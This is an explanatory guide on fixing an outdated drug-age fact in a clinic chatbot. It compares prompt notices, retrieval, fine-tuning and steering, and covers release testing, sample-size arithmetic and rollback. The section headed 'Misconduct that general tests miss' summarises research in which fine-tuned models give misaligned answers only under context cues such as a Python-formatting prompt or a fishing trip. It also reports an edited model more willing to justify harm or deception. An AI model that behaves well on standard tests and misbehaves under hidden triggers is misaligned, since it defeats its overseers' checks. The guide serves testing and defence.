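Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't rewrite a belief. It could help a chatbot that has learned the new minimum age for pitolisant but drafts a letter based on the old one. If the chatbot still believes the minimum age is 18, the same steering might cause it to wrongly correct a doctor who has the age right.

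Researchers ran all these editing and steering experiments on open models, most with fewer than 10 billion weights. Chen and colleagues, for example, steered only Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. None of this work shows that probes, steering or direct editing can correct a wrong belief in the leading models of late 2026. The developer of a closed model could test these tools on its weights, but a clinic that rents the model can't.

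## Choosing a method and testing the fix before release

Few operators can use direct editing, so most choose among a notice, retrieval, fine-tuning and retraining. The table compares these methods for a single correction, with rough time estimates for a small team that has already written its test questions.

| | Notice | Retrieval | Question-and-answer fine-tuning | Document fine-tuning | Retraining |
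|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | System prompt | Software around the model, and a document store | Weights or a fine-tuning service | Weights, or a service that trains on whole texts | Weights and a large body of text; from scratch, the full collection |
| Time to deploy | Hours | Weeks to build, then minutes per document | Days | One to two weeks | Weeks to months |
| Running cost | Low | Highest, because each question adds passages | Hosting only | Hosting only | Hosting only |
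| Reach of the correction | Every conversation that contains the notice | Questions for which the search finds the passage | Trained questions, and some related ones | Usually related tasks too | Broad, if new text outweighs old |
| Range of side effects | Any conversation with the notice | Answers that receive poor passages | Any answer | Any answer | Any answer |
| Undoing it | Delete the notice | Replace the document | Remove the adapter or restore the old weights | Remove the adapter or restore the old weights | Return to the old model |
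| When the base model changes | Copy the notice and retest | Keep the store and retest | Train again | Train again on the saved documents | Repeat it, or correct the next model's training text |

### What the methods cost

Suppose a notice is 80 tokens long and the clinic's chatbot runs on Claude Fable 5.2. According to claudefa.st, an independent guide, Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens of input, or $0.20 for text it has recently processed and cached. Over a million requests, the notice would cost $640 without caching and $16 with it. Anthropic keeps cached text for only five minutes by default, so the notice would often cost more than $16 if the chatbot had little traffic. Retrieved passages totalling 1,500 tokens would cost about $12,000 over the same requests, and caching would save little because the passages differ from question to question.

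Training itself costs little. Tinker, a service from the company Thinking Machines, trains open models for customers who have no hardware of their own. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists its price for training Qwen3-8B as $0.44 per million tokens from July 2026. At that price, one run on Slocum and colleagues' standard file, which has roughly 40 million tokens including its web pages, costs around $18. Writing the documents adds $16 to $80. Most of the cost is staff time for checking the documents and testing the result, which the operator has to repeat after every failed attempt.

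### Which conditions favour which method

A fact that changes often belongs in the prompt or the document store. An operator can revise a notice there in minutes, but updating a trained model takes new data, another training run and a full set of tests. The FDA, for example, has changed pitolisant's approved uses three times. Business Standard's *Lupin receives USFDA approval for Pitolisant Tablets, 4.45 mg and 17.8 mg* (2026) reports that the agency also approved a generic version in August 2026, so a notice that mentions only the brand name Wakix is now incomplete.

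Retrieval is also the best choice when an answer must cite a source, because the software can show the doctor the passage, its date and a link to the label. A fine-tuned model can give the right age, but it has no record of which document the age came from, and a citation it generates from memory may be made up.

When many related facts need correcting, the choice depends on how people use them. If doctors mostly look up one age or dose at a time, retrieval is enough. If the chatbot has to combine a dozen changed rules in a treatment plan, a search may miss some of them, so document fine-tuning becomes more attractive. Document fine-tuning also suits a model that keeps overriding correct retrieved passages, or one that has to work where search is unavailable.

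Question-and-answer fine-tuning is harder to recommend for a correction alone, since models often recited the new fact without applying it. It makes more sense when the operator also wants to change one of the model's habits, such as failing to mention that a doctor's request relies on an outdated rule. Retraining is worthwhile mainly for a developer who is about to train a new model anyway, or who has found hundreds of errors from the same bad sources.

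An operator without access to the weights can usually use only notices and retrieval, especially now that some companies are closing their fine-tuning services. Switching to an open model removes that limit. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tinker had opened to all customers and could train models as large as Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. But a clinic shouldn't give up a much better closed model just to correct one drug's minimum age by training.

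Putting the right text in the prompt doesn't always produce a correct and complete answer either, even with the newest models. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline, for 1,709 real revisions. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized the change in 98.0% of cases and gave a clinically correct answer in 91.6%, but included every relevant detail of the new recommendation in only 77.9%. Some omissions were minor, but in a sample of 300 answers, two clinicians found 144 that applied the change incompletely and judged 61 of those clinically wrong.

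Changes that widened eligibility, as the FDA's did for pitolisant, were among the harder cases. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 10.6% of its answers about such changes, compared with 3.0% when a guideline added something new. Telling the model to prioritize the revised evidence lowered the overall rate of outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% but didn't significantly increase the share of complete answers. Answers were also less likely to include all of a longer recommendation, so a notice should be short. The operator should also test one wording that mentions the old rule and one that omits it, because Zeng and colleagues always included the old recommendation, which may have encouraged the models to repeat it.

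### The release test in order

The tests most likely to reject a bad fix come first, so that the operator doesn't spend time on the later ones for nothing.

1. Run the target, implication, neighbour and unrelated questions on the corrected version, and run them again on the original with the same settings. The second run of the original shows how many answers turn wrong by chance.
2. Challenge the correction over about four turns. The challenger can quote a 2023 label or claim to be a sleep specialist. The chatbot should keep to the new age, but it should also accept a later official label if the user supplies one.
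3. Offer the old and new answers in multiple choice, in every order. Reject a trained model that writes "6" but still favours "18", given the risk found in *Knowingly Wrong*.
4. Test general ability, including knowledge, reasoning, exact instructions and the ability to say "I don't know".
5. Ask open-ended questions about advice, honesty and risk, and read the complete replies. Some of these questions should resemble the training file.

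Adding a notice or a retrieved passage doesn't change the model's weights, so the last two steps can be shorter for those methods. Those steps are still necessary, because a line in a prompt that looks harmless can change the tone of every reply, as happened with Grok.

### How many questions are enough

Passing every question doesn't prove that a model never fails. If its true failure rate is *p* and the questions are independent, the chance that it passes *n* of them in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a perfect score still leaves plausible:

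(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1%.

With no failures in 300 questions, the operator can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than about 1%. When there are no failures, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions, so showing that a chatbot gives the wrong age less than once in 1,000 answers takes about 3,000 questions without a failure. A single failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

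The 300 questions have to differ from one another, because thirty samples of each of ten questions would show little about how the model answers any others. The limit also applies only to questions like the ones in the test, so an operator who tests only in English learns nothing about the failure rate in Spanish.

Detecting a small decline takes many more questions, because the test has to separate it from chance. Suppose the original answers 95% of general questions correctly and the corrected version 93%. The number needed for each model is

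*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07] / (0.95 − 0.93)² ≈ 2,200.

Using 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size. With only 300 questions per model, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to about 89%, but would usually miss a drop to 93%.

Giving both models the same questions and comparing them one by one is more efficient. If 3% of answers change from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, then

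*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 + 0.01) / (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 800.

Public tests such as MMLU contain enough of these questions, but the clinic has to write the 300 about pitolisant itself.

### Misconduct that general tests miss

A model can pass every general behavior test and still misbehave in conversations that resemble its fine-tuning data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports this result after each of three common remedies for emergent misalignment.

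The first remedy is to mix the harmful training examples with harmless ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on data that was 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. On standard questions, such as what the model would wish for, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. They then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as Python code, and the rate rose to 22.3%. In another experiment, 20% of the data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients. None of the model's answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

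The second remedy is to train on harmless examples afterwards. After 10,000 of them, a GPT-4o model previously trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to about 0.1% of standard questions and 0.4% of questions asked with the coding prompt. This worked much better than mixing, but it didn't eliminate the problem.

The third, inoculation prompting, trains the model on examples with a system prompt that requests or permits the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to learn it as its default. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". After this training, even harmless system prompts, including one that called the model truth-seeking, led to misaligned answers that the original model didn't give.

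Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes a model's overall tendencies and also teaches it to behave differently in particular contexts. The remedies reduce the overall change but can leave the context-specific behaviour in place. Standard questions don't reveal this behaviour because they lack the cues that trigger it.

These files contained deliberately harmful or false answers, and an accurate correction about pitolisant should be much safer. But the usual advice is to mix ordinary examples into a correction file, which could hide a problem as well as reduce it. Because the clinic knows what is in its file, it can check for a hidden problem by putting open-ended questions inside a referral letter, a treatment-plan template or a conversation about a child with narcolepsy. If its synthetic documents began with a tag, it should also run some questions with that tag in front.

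### Comparing two models automatically

Written questions cover only the side effects somebody has thought of. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, May 2026) presents a way to search for others by comparing the original model with the changed one.

The method first groups a large collection of prompts by subject and has both models answer them. For each group, a strong language model compares 20 answers from each model and writes a short description of how they differ. A cheaper model then uses this description to score how well a new answer, with no label showing which model wrote it, fits the description of the original model. A statistical test checks whether the scores separate the two models better than chance. Finally, the strong model summarizes the patterns that recur across groups.

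To test this method, the researchers used prompts to give a model one of 36 personalities, such as an interest in music or a desire for power. The method identified the added personality in every run, even from prompts on other subjects. On average, 65% of the groups revealed it.

They then made ten ROME edits to Llama 3 8B. Accuracy on the edited facts rose from 36% to 98%, and the model's answers to yes-or-no personality questions hardly changed, but its longer replies changed a great deal. Using 200 groups of prompts, they confirmed about 91 differences, many of them overlapping. The edited model strayed into Albanian and Soviet politics, probably because one edit gave Tirana, the Albanian capital, as someone's place of death. It also turned ordinary questions into psychological assessments and was more willing to justify harm or deception. A clinic that checked only the ten facts and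 a multiple-choice personality test would have missed these changes and approved the model.

The statistical test aims to keep false findings to an average of 5% of the confirmed differences, but Pope and colleagues did not measure how many were actually false. The test also doesn't limit how many real differences the method misses. With two other judging models, the method confirmed only about half as many differences in the edited model. But it doesn't find differences everywhere. In a model trained to forget Harry Potter, it confirmed none of the 135 differences proposed from personality prompts, though it did find that the model completed sentences about real people and subjects less well.

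Each proposed difference cost about $0.09 to generate and test, or roughly $18 for 200, excluding the cost of producing the two models' answers. A clinic can afford to run the method on every trained candidate at that price. The method compares typical replies and can miss rare failures, so the clinic should add its own prompts to the collection, including some that resemble the training file. Comparing two sets of answers from the original model would also show how many false differences to expect.

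### A decision about pitolisant

Suppose the clinic runs an open model, so it can try a notice, retrieval and document fine-tuning. Before testing, it decides that the corrected model may give no wrong answers to the 300 reworded questions and at most five to the 300 implication questions. On the neighbour questions, the corrected model may make at most five more errors than the original model. It must also keep the correct answer in at least 85 of 100 challenges. The results in this table are invented for illustration.

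| Illustrative result | No fix | Notice | Retrieval | Document fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions wrong, of 300 | 294 | 0 | 21 | 4 |
| Implication questions wrong, of 300 | 288 | 9 | 30 | 18 |
| Neighbour questions wrong, of 300 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| Gave up the new age when challenged, of 100 | – | 12 | 9 | 6 |

Retrieval fails on the reworded questions. In this example, the search finds the label 96% of the time and the model uses it correctly in 97% of those cases, so by the earlier formula about 93% of answers are right. Document fine-tuning holds up best when challenged, but it makes 12 more neighbour errors than the original model. Adding more examples about other drugs might fix that, but would require another training run and round of tests.

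The notice fails only on the implication questions. The clinic reads the nine wrong answers and finds that in seven, the chatbot wrote a letter refusing the drug to a child without objecting. The clinic adds a sentence to the notice: "Before drafting a letter or plan, check any stated age limit for pitolisant against this notice." Because it used those questions to improve the fix, it needs 300 new ones for a fair test. With the revised notice, the chatbot gets three of them wrong, so the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.6%. The clinic repeats the other tests, finds no new problems and chooses the notice.

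With 60 corrections rather than one, the notices would crowd every prompt, and the clinic would have good reason to improve its search instead. It might also choose retrieval if its doctors needed to see the label before they prescribed.

### Staged release and rollback

Test questions never match real use exactly, so the clinic should release the fix in stages. It can first run the corrected chatbot on copies of real requests without showing users the answers. Next, its own staff can use it, then 5% of users, then everyone. At each stage somebody has to read a sample of replies, because users may not complain about a wrong answer that sounds confident.

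A fault that occurs in one in 200 conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 600. If the chatbot handles 2,000 conversations a day, the 5% stage would reach 600 in six days. But perhaps only 20 conversations a month concern pitolisant. The staged release would therefore be a good check for side effects on other subjects, but evidence about the drug would still come almost entirely from the written tests.

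The clinic should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the fix, such as a single wrong dose or a second refusal letter based on the outdated age, and should practise withdrawing it. Deleting a notice affects only new requests, and a long conversation may still contain earlier answers that relied on it. With LoRA, the clinic should keep the adapter in a separate file, because subtracting an adapter after merging it into the main weights and rounding the result may not restore the original weights exactly.

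Withdrawing a correction also brings back the error it was meant to fix, so the clinic needs a fallback. This might be a notice in place of a faulty fine-tuned model, or an instruction to refer every question about pitolisant's age limit to a pharmacist.

### A log of corrections and later upkeep

Each correction should have an entry in a log, so that someone who wasn't involved can check it, repeat it or undo it.

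| Item | Entry for pitolisant |
|---|---|
| Old claim | The US minimum age is 18 |
| Correction | From age 6 for excessive daytime sleepiness or cataplexy in narcolepsy, as of February 2026 |
| Source | The FDA label, with a saved copy |
| Fix | The exact notice, its version number and every place it runs |
| Evidence | Questions, settings and full replies from both versions |
| Approval | Name and date |
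| Fallback | Refer questions about the age limit to a pharmacist |
| Next check | After any change to the label or model, and every three months |

The regular check matters because a correction can go out of date. If the FDA lowered the age again, the notice would make the chatbot repeat the old limit even if a newer model had learned the right one. An outdated correction would be harder to notice if it had been trained into the model, because it wouldn't appear in the prompt.

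The clinic should keep the log, questions and notices in its own files. OpenAI scheduled its hosted testing service and its store of reusable prompts to shut down on November 30, 2026, and told customers to move their prompts into their own software.

Providers can also retire models on short notice. OpenAI promises at least six months' warning for generally available models, but gave only three for GPT-4o mini. The shutdown date can depend on who hosts the model. Microsoft lists March 31, 2027 as the retirement date for fine-tuned copies of one GPT-4o version, more than two months after OpenAI shuts down the same version.

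When a replacement model arrives, the clinic should first run the target questions on it without any fix. If the model already gives the right age and applies it, the clinic can retire the correction. Otherwise, the clinic can copy the notice or reconnect the document store. An adapter works only with the weights it was trained on, so fine-tuning has to start again from the saved files. In each case the clinic has to repeat the release test, because the new model may apply the same notice differently.
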